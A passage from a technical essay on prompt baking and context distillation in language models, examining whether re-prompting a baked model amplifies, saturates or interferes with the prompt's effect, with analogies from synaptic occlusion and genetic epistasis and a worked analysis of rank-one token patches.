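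ASDiv is also the only benchmark where their text gives enough numbers to estimate what exact addition would produce. The original model must have scored about 79.3% without the examples and 79.5% with them. Adding the same gain again would give 79.7%, so the re-prompted baked model's 80.2% is nominally more than additive. But the prompt's own effect is so small that it could easily be noise, so any estimate of how it combines with another effect is unreliable. They also write that baking produced significant gains over the unprompted original on all six benchmarks. On ASDiv, this can only be true if the baked model without its examples also beat the prompted original, in which case part of the 0.7-point gain over the prompted original was there before re-prompting.

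The third benchmark for which they claim a gain from re-prompting is MBPP, the set of short Python programs. They claim none for ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge or CommonsenseQA, so those three count as saturation or interference. The three benchmarks with a gain require the model to produce a number or a working program, while the other three are multiple-choice tests, where it only needs to pick the right letter. With three benchmarks of each type, this pattern could be a coincidence.

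Their test of forgetting is a partial control. They gave each baked model the worked examples of the other benchmarks, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. If a gain came from having any adapter, the model with GSM8K's examples baked in should also do better on other benchmarks, and a model with another benchmark's examples baked in should do better on GSM8K. A stricter control would also give the baked model a reworded version of its own prompt, to test whether the gain depends on the exact text.

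"Prompt Baking" reports that when the baked prompt is an instruction, re-prompting often yields sizeable gains over the baked model. The baked models had come within 8% of the prompted original on held-out questions, so some of the gain may only have closed that gap. One instruction tells the model to reply with the user's words in reverse order. An answer either does this or doesn't, so re-prompting can only make the model follow the instruction more often. With the "always sad" prompt, answers can become sadder even when all of them are already sad.

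Bhargava and colleagues claim a change of this second kind. They write that re-prompting gives "semantically extended versions of the model rather than mere probability saturation", meaning that the model goes further in the direction of the prompt instead of only becoming more certain of the words it already preferred. But their published curve of negative sentiment covers only the baked model without the prompt and the original model with and without it, so it cannot show whether the re-prompted model's answers were sadder. Their results for news items also leave out the re-prompted model, and compare only the baked model and the prompted original.

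### An earlier hint

Askell and colleagues came close to testing re-prompting in 2021. They compared a model distilled from their long prompt of fourteen conversations with a model fine-tuned on the text of that prompt. Using about 200 pairs of answers to questions about helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters, they measured how often each model gave the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. The distilled model did better, but its advantage shrank a lot when they gave both models a short prompt of two conversations.

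One possible reason is that the distilled model was close to saturation, having already absorbed most of what such a prompt can do, so the short prompt helped it less than it helped the fine-tuned model. Another is that the short prompt showed the fine-tuned model the format of a conversation, which fine-tuning on the text had not taught it to adopt from the start. A shrinking gap doesn't show whether the distilled model got better, stayed the same or got worse. The short prompt also differed from the distilled one, and a test of 200 pairs has a standard error of nearly three points for a model that is right 80% of the time. The result is compatible with saturation, but it measures the difference between two trained models, whereas the four-condition design measures how each model responds to the prompt.

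### More of the behaviour, or better answers

A sadness score measures the behaviour that the "always sad" prompt asks for, but accuracy on maths problems does not measure the behaviour that the GSM8K prompt demonstrates. That prompt consists of eight solved problems, each with a few lines of reasoning followed by "The final answer is" and a number, so it shows the model how to reason briefly and finish in a fixed format. Re-prompting could strengthen that behaviour without changing accuracy, for example if the model already reasoned well. It could also raise accuracy by making the model use the format more consistently, so that the marking program recognises more of its answers.

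A more general possibility is that the outputs become more certain. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and highest when every token is equally likely. In the running example, the entropy is 0.67 nats when "gloomy" has a probability of 0.6, and 0.33 nats when re-prompting raises that probability to 0.9.

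Lower entropy can raise accuracy on long problems, because one wrong token may spoil the whole answer. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, with a 0.2% chance of sampling a wrong token at each step. The chance of a solution with no mistakes is 0.998 to the power of 100, or 82%. If the model becomes more certain and the error rate halves, the chance rises to 90%, even though the model has learned no mathematics. This works only when the program samples tokens at random, because a program that always takes the most probable token would make the same choices anyway.

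Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, found evidence that certainty matters in on-policy context distillation, where the student writes the text. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems. The teacher's context usually contains a correct solution to the problem, but they replaced it with solutions to other problems, general examples of good reasoning, or wrong solutions. The student still improved substantially, and in some settings did better than with the correct solutions.

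They then used three general instructions that contained no information about the problems. "Brief" told the teacher to cut unnecessary reasoning and answer as quickly as possible. "Decisive" told it to commit to one approach without backtracking. "Critical" told it to question every step and consider alternatives. The table shows the average gains on three sets of problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions. The entropy column shows how much more certain the context made the teacher's outputs.

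| Teacher's context | Gain in accuracy (points) | Reduction in teacher's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Brief" | 17.5 | large |
| "Decisive" | 16.9 | large |
| Correct solution | 10.6 | small |
| "Critical" | 1.7 | little or none |

The instructions that reduced entropy most also gave the largest gains. But the correct solutions gave a gain of 10.6 points with little reduction in entropy, so lower entropy cannot explain all the gains. Four contexts are also too few to separate the effect of entropy from that of other differences, such as answer length. Hao and colleagues tested the students without their contexts, so they measured what distillation adds to accuracy but did not test whether re-prompting lowers entropy further. It would if the prompt and the adapter both made the same tokens more likely, as in the running example.

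*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found that the content of the context explains only part of the gain. On four sets of competition problems, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 34.0% right before training, 38.1% after distillation with the full solution in the teacher's context, and 36.9% after distillation with an unrelated context. The unrelated context therefore gave about 70% of the gain. The answers also became longer, from about 18,600 tokens before training to 19,800 with the unrelated context and 21,400 with the full solution, so brevity doesn't explain the gain here, although it may for the "Brief" instruction.

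These results make the GSM8K gain hard to interpret as a stronger version of the prompt's effect. A test could compare the gain from re-prompting the baked model with the gain from giving it a short general instruction, such as "Brief". If the gains were equal, the worked examples would add nothing specific.

Researchers can also measure a prompted behaviour directly in maths tasks. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) used a task that requires calculations in base 9 and measured the share of the student's calculations that were in base 9 rather than base 10. With a full worked reference in the teacher's context and the teacher's weights frozen, the student wrote only 7% of its calculations in base 9. With just the final answer as a hint, the share stayed below 4% in every version of the training. Measuring how often the student uses the method before and after the context is put back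 would show whether re-prompting strengthens what the context taught, regardless of how many answers are right.

### Later studies

Most later work on distilling contexts reports three of the four conditions, leaving out the student with its context back. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* compares the original model, with and without the context, to students running without it. Jin and colleagues do the same with their prompted control. Their original model averaged 69.0 over six benchmarks with the best prompting method, while their student scored 73.3 without any context. Developers have a practical reason to stop there, because they distil a context so that they won't have to include it. Jin and colleagues put the saving at 500 to 1,500 tokens per question. But without the fourth score, these comparisons can't distinguish saturation from amplification or interference.

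A limited search found no independent replication of Bhargava and colleagues' re-prompting gains, and no later study that repeated their test with the same method on a different model. Their evidence for amplification comes from one small model.

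## Does amplification show separate pathways?

Suppose that putting a baked prompt back does strengthen its effect, as the 2024 experiments suggest. It is tempting to conclude that the prompt and the adapter work through different parts of the model. If they worked through the same parts, baking would already have done whatever the prompt could do there, and the prompt would have nothing left to add. Written out in full, the argument is:

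1. Baking reproduces the prompt's effect on the model's output.
2. If baking does so through the prompt's own pathway, that pathway is already fully engaged in the baked model.
3. A fully engaged pathway cannot respond to the prompt again.
4. Putting the prompt back strengthens the behaviour beyond the level of the original prompted model.
5. Therefore baking works, at least in part, through a different pathway.

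The conclusion follows if the four premises are true. In a companion argument, saturation is a sign that the prompt and the adapter share a pathway.

Bhargava and colleagues make neither argument. They interpret the gains from re-prompting as further movement in a meaningful direction in weight space. They expect baked weights to suit the model's existing patterns of reasoning, because the same model produces both the prompted and the baked behaviour. If anything, these remarks fit a shared pathway better than a separate one, but they are about weights, and a single direction in weight space could affect many pathways.

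### Matching an effect and exhausting it

Most of the premises hold up reasonably well. Baked models come close to the prompted model's output on the published tests, and where they fall short, the prompt has room to add something. The evidence for gains from re-prompting is thin, but one can accept them for the sake of argument. A fully engaged pathway cannot respond further, almost by definition, if "fully engaged" means that a stronger input no longer produces a stronger output. The doubtful premise is that training leaves the pathway itself unchanged.

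Baking trains a model to match the effect of one particular prompt, which doesn't require pushing the mechanism behind that effect to its limit. Similarly, two radios can match at volume 4 when both go up to 10. The premise that a baked model has the prompt's pathway fully engaged is therefore weak.

Language models respond to prompts by degrees. As Bigelow and colleagues gave a model more examples of a persona's answers, the probability of the persona's answer rose slowly at first, then quickly as it passed one half, and then levelled off. On some tasks, models keep improving with dozens or hundreds of examples. Baking in a short list of examples could therefore leave a model partway up the curve, where the same mechanism can still respond to more. If a list longer than the eight examples in the GSM8K prompt would have raised accuracy further, the mechanism could still respond to more examples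 after those eight.

Bigelow and colleagues may also have found a counterexample to the argument. They propose that steering changes the model's initial belief in a concept, and that the examples supply evidence for the same concept. If they are right, two influences can act on the same internal quantity and still add. But influences on separate quantities could add in the same way, so the good fit of their formula doesn't show which account is correct.

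### A unit with a maximum

A toy model shows why headroom matters. A unit outputs its input up to a maximum of 1, and the prompt and the adapter each supply some of that input. The total output represents the strength of the behaviour, on a scale such as log-odds where separate contributions add.

Suppose the prompt and the adapter feed the same unit, whose output cannot exceed 1.0. If each supplies 0.4, the original model with its prompt and the baked model without it both reach 0.4, and putting the prompt back gives 0.8. This is amplification, although everything passes through one unit. If each supplies 1.0 instead, the unit is already at its maximum, and re-prompting leaves the output at 1.0.

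Now suppose the prompt and the adapter have separate units, both feeding an output capped at 1. With inputs of 0.4, re-prompting again gives 0.8. With inputs of 1.0, re-prompting leaves the output at 1.0, so the behaviour saturates even though the pathways are separate.

| Re-prompted output | Headroom left (0.4 from each) | No headroom left (1.0 from each) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared unit | 0.8, amplification | 1.0, saturation |
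| Two separate units, output capped at 1 | 0.8, amplification | 1.0, saturation |

The two rows are identical, so the outcome depends on headroom and not on whether the pathways are shared. Intermediate results don't distinguish the two cases either. If the prompt and the adapter each supply 0.7, re-prompting raises the output from 0.7 to 1.0 in both rows. This partial addition reflects how close the inputs are to the limit and is not evidence that the pathways partly overlap.

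Whether the prompt and the adapter share a unit does matter if the prompt drives its unit to the maximum while the output can still rise. Without the cap on the output, if the prompt and the adapter each supply 1.0, one shared unit still gives 1.0, but two separate units give 2.0. Amplification then supports the argument for separate pathways, but a researcher would first have to show that these conditions hold.

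Some made-up probabilities show how much this condition matters. Suppose a researcher thinks that shared and separate pathways are equally likely, and expects amplification 80% of the time if they are shared and 90% if they are separate. Seeing amplification then raises the probability of separate pathways from 50% to only about 53%. If the researcher has first made sure that the prompt is at its maximum and the output is not, the figures might be 10% and 70%, and the same observation would raise the probability to about 88%.

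### Changed gain and interference

So far the adapter has only supplied an input. But training changes the weights, so it could also make the model respond more strongly to the prompt. Suppose the adapter doubles the shared unit's gain, the factor that multiplies its input, from 1 to 2 and also supplies an input of 0.2. Without the prompt, the output is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which matches the original prompted model. Putting back a prompt that supplies 0.4 gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. That is more than the 0.8 that simple addition predicts, even though the adapter and the prompt act through the same unit.

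Even when the prompt drives a unit to its maximum, amplification may not show separate pathways, because baking can change the unit's gain. If the prompt supplies the maximum input of 1.0, a baked model with doubled gain needs an input of only 0.5 to match the prompted output. Putting the prompt back raises the input to 1.0 and the output to 2.0, the same as two separate units would give. The baking loss doesn't rule out this change in gain.

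Separate pathways can also suppress each other. Suppose the prompt and the adapter each add 0.4 to their own unit and subtract 0.3 from the other's, and neither unit's output can fall below zero. Either input alone gives 0.4, because the other unit is already at zero. Together they give 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is interference. If each subtracts 0.2 instead, together they give 0.4, the same as either alone. This looks like saturation, even though the pathways are separate and both units are far below their maximum.

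Bhargava and colleagues found that baked models lost a little accuracy when given worked examples from other benchmarks, which may be interference of this kind. A baked prompt could in principle interfere with its own written version in the same way.

### Occlusion at synapses

Neuroscientists use similar reasoning to test whether two treatments change synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by the same mechanism. One treatment occludes another if the second has little or no effect after the first. Lisman (2017), in *Criteria for identifying the molecular basis of the engram (CaMKII, PKMzeta)*, describes this test for long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse that probably underlies memory. A researcher adds an activated protein to a neuron, which strengthens its synapses, and then stimulates the neuron strongly enough to produce all the potentiation it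 can show. If the protein belongs to the normal pathway, the stimulation should add less potentiation than usual, or none. If the stimulation adds the usual amount, the protein works in some other way.

Lisman uses the occlusion test mainly to rule proteins out. Any protein that potentiation requires can pass it, whether the protein triggers the change, stores it or carries out its effects, so passing doesn't show which role the protein plays. Saturation in a baked model would have the same limitation, since the prompt and the adapter might share only one late step.

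The outcome can depend heavily on the experiment, as it did with an enzyme called PKM-zeta. Adding the active enzyme to slices of brain tissue strengthened synapses and made further potentiation impossible. But when researchers made neurons in living animals overproduce the enzyme, the synapses became stronger and later potentiation increased too. One group concluded that PKM-zeta adjusts potentiation and isn't essential for maintaining it. This resembles the case of changed gain in the toy model, where the first treatment increases the response to the second. Unused headroom could explain why the enzyme failed to block potentiation, but not why potentiation became larger than normal.

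A carefully designed occlusion experiment starts with a dose that produces the full effect. *On the Mechanism of Synaptic Depression Induced by CaMKIIN* compares two treatments that weaken synapses. The researchers applied one for 30 minutes because earlier work had shown that this produced the maximum weakening. They gave the treatments in both orders and compared each one's effect when given second with its effect when given first. They rescaled the response to its level just before the second treatment, then measured that treatment's effect. Neither treatment occluded the other, which counts against a shared mechanism.

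A re-prompting experiment doesn't need to add the prompt and the adapter in both orders, because they act at the same time. Subtracting the baked model's score from the re-prompted model's score gives the prompt's effect in a baked model, and subtracting the prompted original model's score from that same score gives the adapter's effect in a prompted model.

Occlusion is also more convincing if the experimenter can show that the measured response could still increase. *Stimulus-Selective Response Plasticity in Primary Visual Cortex* gives an example. The visual cortex responds more strongly to a pattern after repeated viewing, and electrical stimulation of the brain region that sends it input also increases its responses. Each treatment prevented the other from increasing the response further. But after several days of viewing one pattern, stimulation still increased the response to new patterns,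 so the recorded signal could still rise even though the response to the familiar pattern had stopped growing.

### Double mutants

Geneticists ask a similar question in epistasis analysis, where they combine two mutations. *A tale of two serines* gives the usual rules for mutations that make yeast more sensitive to radiation. If yeast with both mutations (the double mutant) is no more sensitive than yeast with the stronger one alone, the two genes probably belong to the same pathway. If the double mutant's sensitivity is the sum of the two single mutants' sensitivities, one interpretation is that the genes act independently on different kinds of damage. If the double mutant is much more sensitive than either single mutant, the genes probably act on the same damage through independent pathways.

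Scale matters for these rules, as it does for the re-prompting results. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* treats independent effects as multiplicative, so a 20-fold effect and a 10-fold effect should together produce a 200-fold effect. Multiplying effects is the same as adding their logarithms, as with odds and log-odds. The paper also warns that two genes may act in the same pathway even if their combined effect is larger than expected.

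A more serious limitation is that the classic rules for ordering genes in a pathway treat every component as either on or off, which leaves out intermediate levels of activity (*Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data*). A mutation that only weakens a gene produces an intermediate level, and a baked prompt might too.

Wu, Daniels and DiAntonio (2007), in *DFsn collaborates with Highwire to down-regulate the Wallenda/DLK kinase*, dealt with this problem in fruit flies. Mutations in either of two genes, *highwire* and *DFsn*, make nerve endings on muscles overgrow. They counted the branch points in the nerve endings on one muscle:

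| Flies | Average number of branch points |
|---|---|
| Normal | 2.2 |
| Weak *highwire* mutation | 4.3 |
| Partial *DFsn* mutation | 6.5 |
| Weak *highwire* and partial *DFsn* mutations | 10.8 |
| Complete loss of *highwire* | 9.6 |
| Complete loss of *highwire* and partial *DFsn* mutation | 7.4 |

The weak *highwire* mutation adds 2.1 branch points and the *DFsn* mutation adds 4.3, so simple addition predicts 8.6 in flies with both. The actual figure was 10.8. The reasoning used for amplification would treat this as evidence of separate pathways, but Wu and colleagues recognised that it was equally consistent with the two proteins working together, so they added the *DFsn* mutation to flies that had lost *highwire* function completely. Separate pathways should have produced still more overgrowth, but the *DFsn* mutation added none. They also cite evidence that nerve endings in flies with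 a strong *highwire* mutation can still grow further, so a limit on growth does not explain the result. Their conclusion that the two proteins work together also rests on their finding that the proteins bind to each other.

Complete loss of *highwire* corresponds to a prompt at its maximum effect, and the weak mutation to an ordinary prompt. For both mutations and prompts, adding a second influence to a partial one doesn't show whether the two share a pathway.

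If the output is already at its limit, a partial effect can be more useful than a complete one. *The Caenorhabditis elegans Iodotyrosine Deiodinase Ortholog SUP-18* describes two mutations in worms that each fully correct a movement defect. Combining them would show nothing, since worms with either one already move normally. The researchers therefore used worms with only one mutant copy of each gene, which partially corrected the defect. Worms with both mutations moved only slightly better than worms with one alone, scoring 23.7 against 21.6. When the researchers replaced one mutation with another in the same gene that was equally strong alone, the combination scored 28.5 against 21.3. The small gain in the first comparison therefore wasn't due to a limit on movement.

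### Treatments that come in degrees

Deleting a gene removes its function completely, but a prompt has no obvious maximum strength. Prompts are more like diets in this way. Eating less lengthens the lives of yeast, worms, flies and mammals up to a point, after which starvation shortens them. *Optimizing Dietary Restriction for Genetic Epistasis Analysis and Gene Discovery* argues that researchers who combine two treatments must maximise the lifespan gain from one before adding the other. Otherwise, the second may add to the gain through the same pathway. Researchers also have to find the best diet separately for each genetic type, partly because a mutation in a nutrient-sensing gene can itself act like a mild diet.

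Prompt strength may have an optimum, as steering strength did in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, and a baked model may reach its optimum at a weaker prompt than the original model does. The best prompt for the original could then be too strong for the baked model, and the result would look like interference. Testing several prompt strengths on both models would show whether this happens.

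*Different dietary restriction regimens extend lifespan* illustrates the problem with partial treatments. Restricting food lengthened life by about 18% both in normal worms and in worms with a mutation that acts as another form of dietary restriction. Food restriction and the mutation together lengthened it by up to 57%. The researchers concluded that the two treatments work through mostly independent but overlapping pathways, but acknowledged that the mutation doesn't remove the gene's function completely. This makes the result harder to interpret, because two partial restrictions acting through a single pathway could also add together.

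The fruit fly study *Both overlapping and independent mechanisms* avoids this difficulty by measuring how much diet alone can extend lifespan. The researchers raised normal flies and flies lacking three insulin-related genes on nine diets, combining three levels of sugar with three levels of yeast. The mutant flies lived at least 21 days longer than normal flies on every diet, including the one on which normal flies lived longest. The mutation therefore extended lifespan beyond what any diet in the experiment could, and the researchers concluded that it works at least partly through an independent mechanism.

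Even this doesn't show that the two pathways are separate throughout. *DAF-2/Insulin-Like Signaling in C. elegans Modifies Effects of Dietary Restriction* notes that dietary restriction can lengthen the lives of worms already long-lived because of a mutation in an insulin-like pathway. But there is evidence that diet and the mutation converge on some of the same genes further along. In a language model, too, the effects of the prompt and the adapter could start in different places and converge in later layers.

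### A better behavioural test

The easiest way to improve the re-prompting experiment is to give the original model the prompt twice. If the behaviour becomes stronger, one copy had not produced the mechanism's full effect, and a similar gain from re-prompting the baked model would not be surprising.

A fuller test would follow the design of the diet experiments:

1. Choose a behaviour and a prompt that can be strengthened in steps, for example by adding worked examples.
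2. Strengthen the prompt until the original model's response levels off, then continue for a few more steps to check that it doesn't fall or start rising again.
3. Check that the output can still rise by some other means, such as adding a steering vector to the activations.
4. Bake in the prompt at the strength where the response levelled off, and confirm that the baked model reaches the same level without it.
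5. Put the prompt back, and compare the result with that level.
6. Check again, in the re-prompted model, that the output can still rise by the other means.

The levelling-off has to appear in the log-odds, because a probability also stops rising when it gets close to 1. For most of their experiments, Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% with 128 examples or fewer, so those behaviours would be poor candidates. A behaviour that settles at a probability of about 0.7, however long the prompt, would suit the test better. In their formula, the log-odds also grow without limit as examples are added. If this held for any number of examples, the prompt would never reach full strength, and the test could not be run with prompts made of examples.

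If the re-prompted model goes beyond the level where the original's response leveled off, the adapter has added something that strengthening the prompt could not. The adapter must then either use a separate pathway or have changed the prompt's pathway, for example by raising its gain. If the output stays at that level and the steering vector can still raise it, the simplest explanation is that the prompt and the adapter share at least one limiting step. That step may come late, after two otherwise separate pathways have merged. Training might instead have made the model less responsive to prompts in general, which would produce the same result without a shared step.

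Further tests would help rule out some of these explanations. A researcher could give the baked model unrelated instructions and check that it follows them as well as the original does. If it doesn't, its weak response to the baked prompt may be part of a general loss of sensitivity. Giving it an unrelated prompt of the same length as the baked one would also show whether any added text strengthens the behaviour. The researcher could then bake an unrelated prompt into another copy of the original model and give that copy the prompt under test, to find out whether any adapter has this effect.

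A researcher could test whether the exact wording matters by comparing the prompt with a paraphrase that has the same effect on the original model. The student never sees the prompt during baking, so the prompt's words have no special connection to the adapter. If the exact prompt strengthened the baked model's behaviour more than the paraphrase did, training would probably have changed how the model responds to those particular words. If both had the same effect, the gain would depend on what the prompt asks for, but this would not show whether the pathways are shared.

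### Crossing half-baking with prompt strength

A test at a single strength cannot distinguish an independent pathway from a change in gain. Half-baking, or stopping training early, lets us vary the adapter's contribution as well as the prompt's. The table shows the toy model's predictions for a model baked halfway to its maximum of 1, with no cap on the output. In the last column, the adapter doubles the shared unit's gain and supplies an input of 0.25.

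| Prompt strength | Original model | Half-baked, shared unit | Half-baked, separate units | Half-baked, shared unit with doubled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

All three half-baked models give 0.5 without the prompt. With a prompt of strength 0.5, the shared-unit and separate-unit models still give the same output. They differ only when the prompt is strong enough to reach the original model's limit. With a shared unit, baking lets the model reach the same limit with a weaker prompt. With separate units, baking raises the limit by the amount the adapter contributes.

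Doubling the gain also raises the limit, but it makes the output rise twice as fast as the prompt gets stronger. The comparison at weak prompt strengths is necessary because a smaller change in gain can reach the same limit as separate units. For example, an adapter that multiplied the gain by 1.5 and still gave 0.5 without a prompt would have a limit of 1.5, the same as separate units. But at a prompt strength of 0.5, it would give 1.25, while separate units would give 1.0.

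Real models won't have such sharp limits. The grid can distinguish a shared unit from separate ones only if the log-odds curve bends within the measured range of prompts. If the log-odds rise in a straight line over that whole range, moving the line left gives the same result as moving it up.

A half-baked model may also differ from a weakened version of the fully baked one, because training could use one pathway early on and another later. The researcher can check this by fully baking in a weaker prompt that produces the same unprompted level. If the two models respond differently when the prompt returns, their unprompted level isn't enough to predict the effect of re-prompting, and a fit of the toy model to the grid would be misleading. Behaviours such as persona or tone are better suited to this test than facts, for which half-baking worked less well.

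## A weight change that exactly replaces a prompt

Training produces a baked adapter through many small adjustments, and it is hard to predict from the procedure how the adapter will behave when the prompt is put back. A formula can also turn a prompt into a weight change, without training. This change reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, though only for one token at a time, so one can calculate what happens when the prompt is put back.

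Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived the formula to help explain how a model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

### The formula for one token

A prompt can influence the feed-forward block at a later position only by changing the vector that attention passes to it. Let a be that vector without the prompt and a + d the vector with it. The block first multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W, giving Wa without the prompt and Wa + Wd with it.

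To get the second product without the prompt, we need a matrix M that satisfies (W + M)a = Wa + Wd, or Ma = Wd. The formula is

M = W d aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is the vector a written as a row and |a|² is its squared length. Multiplying M by a gives Wd, because aᵀa equals |a|² and the two cancel. The rest of the feed-forward block then receives the same numbers as it would with the prompt, so its output is the same whatever it computes. Dherin and colleagues call M a token patch.

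M is the product of one column, Wd, and one row, aᵀ/|a|², so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. For any input, M adds a multiple of Wd proportional to the input's component along a. If the input is perpendicular to a, M adds nothing and the layer's output is unchanged.

The formula divides by |a|², so a must not be zero. It holds for only one token in one context, because a different token has a different a and d. Of all the matrices that satisfy Ma = Wd, M has the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

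The theorem is a fact about matrices and assumes nothing about how the attention block works. It would hold if another kind of network supplied a and d, or if the model were untrained. A model that reads a prompt never computes M. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem and likewise notes that a weight change that could replace a prompt doesn't show that the model processes the prompt that way.

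### Biases, other positions and deeper layers

Real layers also have a skip connection, which adds the attention output to the feed-forward block's output. The change d therefore reaches the layer's output both through the block and around it. M reproduces only the effect through the block. To reproduce the effect around it, Dherin and colleagues add d to the bias, a fixed vector the block adds to its output in its last step. With both changes, the patched layer without the prompt gives exactly the same output as the original layer with it.

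The next layer then receives the same vector as in the prompted model, so the same construction works there and in every later layer. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on small regression problems. The layer outputs of the prompted and modified models agreed to about one part in a million.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, proved a version for every position in the text. It also covers the common design in which a normalisation step rescales the vector before each block. If f is the full input to the feed-forward block without the context and g is the input with it, the change to W is

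W (g − f) fᵀ / |f|²

This is the same formula with f in place of a and g − f in place of d. The bias change is the difference the context makes on the skip route, before normalisation.

Many current models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, have no biases, so d has to go somewhere else. For Llama and similar models, Goldwaser and colleagues add a second rank-one change to the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Gemma also normalises the block's output and multiplies it by a trainable scale, and they adjust this scale. This requires dividing by each number in the output, which fails if any is zero and is unstable if any is close to zero. They also prove that an exact replacement is not guaranteed for a layer that normalises its output without a trainable scale, though they say no real model uses this design.

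They tested the method on a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each token, they computed new patches to replace the prompt and all the text written so far, then compared the patched model's next token with the prompted model's. The tokens always matched with 32-bit arithmetic. With less precise 16-bit arithmetic, they matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. For Falcon-7B, which doesn't normalise the block's output, the tokens matched every time at both precisions.

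### Putting the prompt back

Dherin and colleagues do not calculate what happens when the prompt returns and the changed weights stay in place. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only their formula. With the prompt back, the input to the patched matrix is a + d, so the product is

(W + M)(a + d) = Wa + Wd + Ma + Md

Ma equals Wd, because M was built that way. Md equals Wd multiplied by a·d/|a|², where a·d is the dot product of the two vectors. The total is

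Wa + Wd (2 + a·d/|a|²)

The original weights with the prompt give Wa + Wd, so the number in brackets is the factor by which re-prompting multiplies the prompt's original effect. Md corresponds to BAδ in the LoRA formula. Baking leaves BAδ unconstrained, but here the patch formula determines Md.

The result can be checked against another form of the patch, which Dherin and colleagues give in an appendix. They write the changed matrix as W(I + d aᵀ/|a|²), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Applying the part in brackets to a + d gives

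a + d + d (a·a + a·d)/|a|² = a + d (2 + a·d/|a|²)

Multiplying by W gives the same total as before.

Two small examples show how much the direction of d matters. Let W be the identity matrix, so the original layer's product is its input, and let a = (2, 0).

Suppose the prompt adds d = (0, 1), which is at right angles to a, so a·d = 0 and the factor is 2. The changed matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Without the prompt, it turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), the same output the original layer gives with the prompt. When the prompt is put back, the input becomes (2, 1) and the output is (2, 2). The prompt originally raised the second number from 0 to 1. The changed matrix and the prompt together raise it to 2, twice the original effect.

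Now suppose the prompt adds d = (−2, 1). Then a·d is −4 and |a|² is 4, so the factor is 2 − 1 = 1. The changed matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 1), and it turns (2, 0) into (0, 1), which is again the output the original layer gives with the prompt. With the prompt back, the input is (0, 1) and the output is still (0, 1), so restoring the prompt has no further effect.

The results differ because the patch adds Wd in proportion to the input's component along a. When d is (0, 1), the prompt doesn't change that component, so the patch adds a full Wd on top of the Wd from the prompt. When d is (−2, 1), the prompt removes that component, so the patch adds nothing to the original weights' output.

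Other directions give other results:

| Prompt's change d | Original layer with the prompt | Patched layer with the prompt | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (8, 3) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (−4, 1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 |

In the bottom row, the prompt and the patch cancel, so the output is what the original layer gave without a prompt. In every row, the prompt and the patch act through the same matrix and everything after it, which is another reason not to infer from amplification that they use separate pathways.

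### Different patches for the same token

The outcome also depends on which patch one chooses. Dherin and colleagues show that every rank-one change that satisfies Ma = Wd has the form

M = W d wᵀ / (w·a)

where w is any vector for which w·a is not zero. The original formula is the case w = a. Repeating the calculation with the general form gives a factor of 2 + (w·d)/(w·a).

In the earlier example with a = (2, 0) and d = (0, 1), the effect doubled. Choosing w = (1, −2) instead gives a factor of 1, so the effect saturates, and w = (1, 2) gives a factor of 3. All three patches give exactly (2, 1) without the prompt, but with the prompt back they give (2, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3) respectively. So the re-prompted result depends on w even when the prompt, token and original weights stay the same, unless d points along the same line as a.

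The two alternative patches each have a Frobenius norm of 1.12, more than twice the original's 0.5. If training favoured small changes, it would favour the original patch in this example, which is the one that doubles the effect. But a trained adapter has to work for many tokens at once, so this preference would not determine the outcome.

### Re-prompting a whole layer

The factor of 2 + a·d/|a|² applies to the product of one matrix. On the skip route, the returning prompt and the changed bias each add d, so the total is a + 2d whatever the direction of d. When d is (−2, 1), the feed-forward block receives the same input as in the original prompted model, but the skip route carries (−2, 2) instead of (0, 1), so the layer as a whole does not saturate even though the matrix does. In a Llama-style layer without biases, the change to the last matrix also adds d a second time whenever the block's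 input saturates.

Normalisation restricts the possible factors. With f and g as the inputs to the feed-forward block without and with the prompt, the factor becomes

1 + f·g/|f|²

If normalisation gives every vector the same length, f·g/|f|² is the cosine of the angle between f and g, so the factor cannot exceed 2. It is close to 2 when the prompt barely turns the vector, 1.5 when the angle is 60 degrees, and 1 when it is 90 degrees. A larger angle gives interference. These limits are approximate because normalisation steps usually include learned scales, which make the lengths slightly unequal. But they suggest that at this point in a modern layer, a prompt that makes a small change to the vector would nearly double its effect, while one that makes a large change would add less than its full effect again.

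### One lasting change for every token

A developer who wants to leave out a prompt needs one weight change that works for every token. This change would have to satisfy Ma = Wd for every pair of a and d, which is generally impossible when there are more tokens than dimensions in the vectors.

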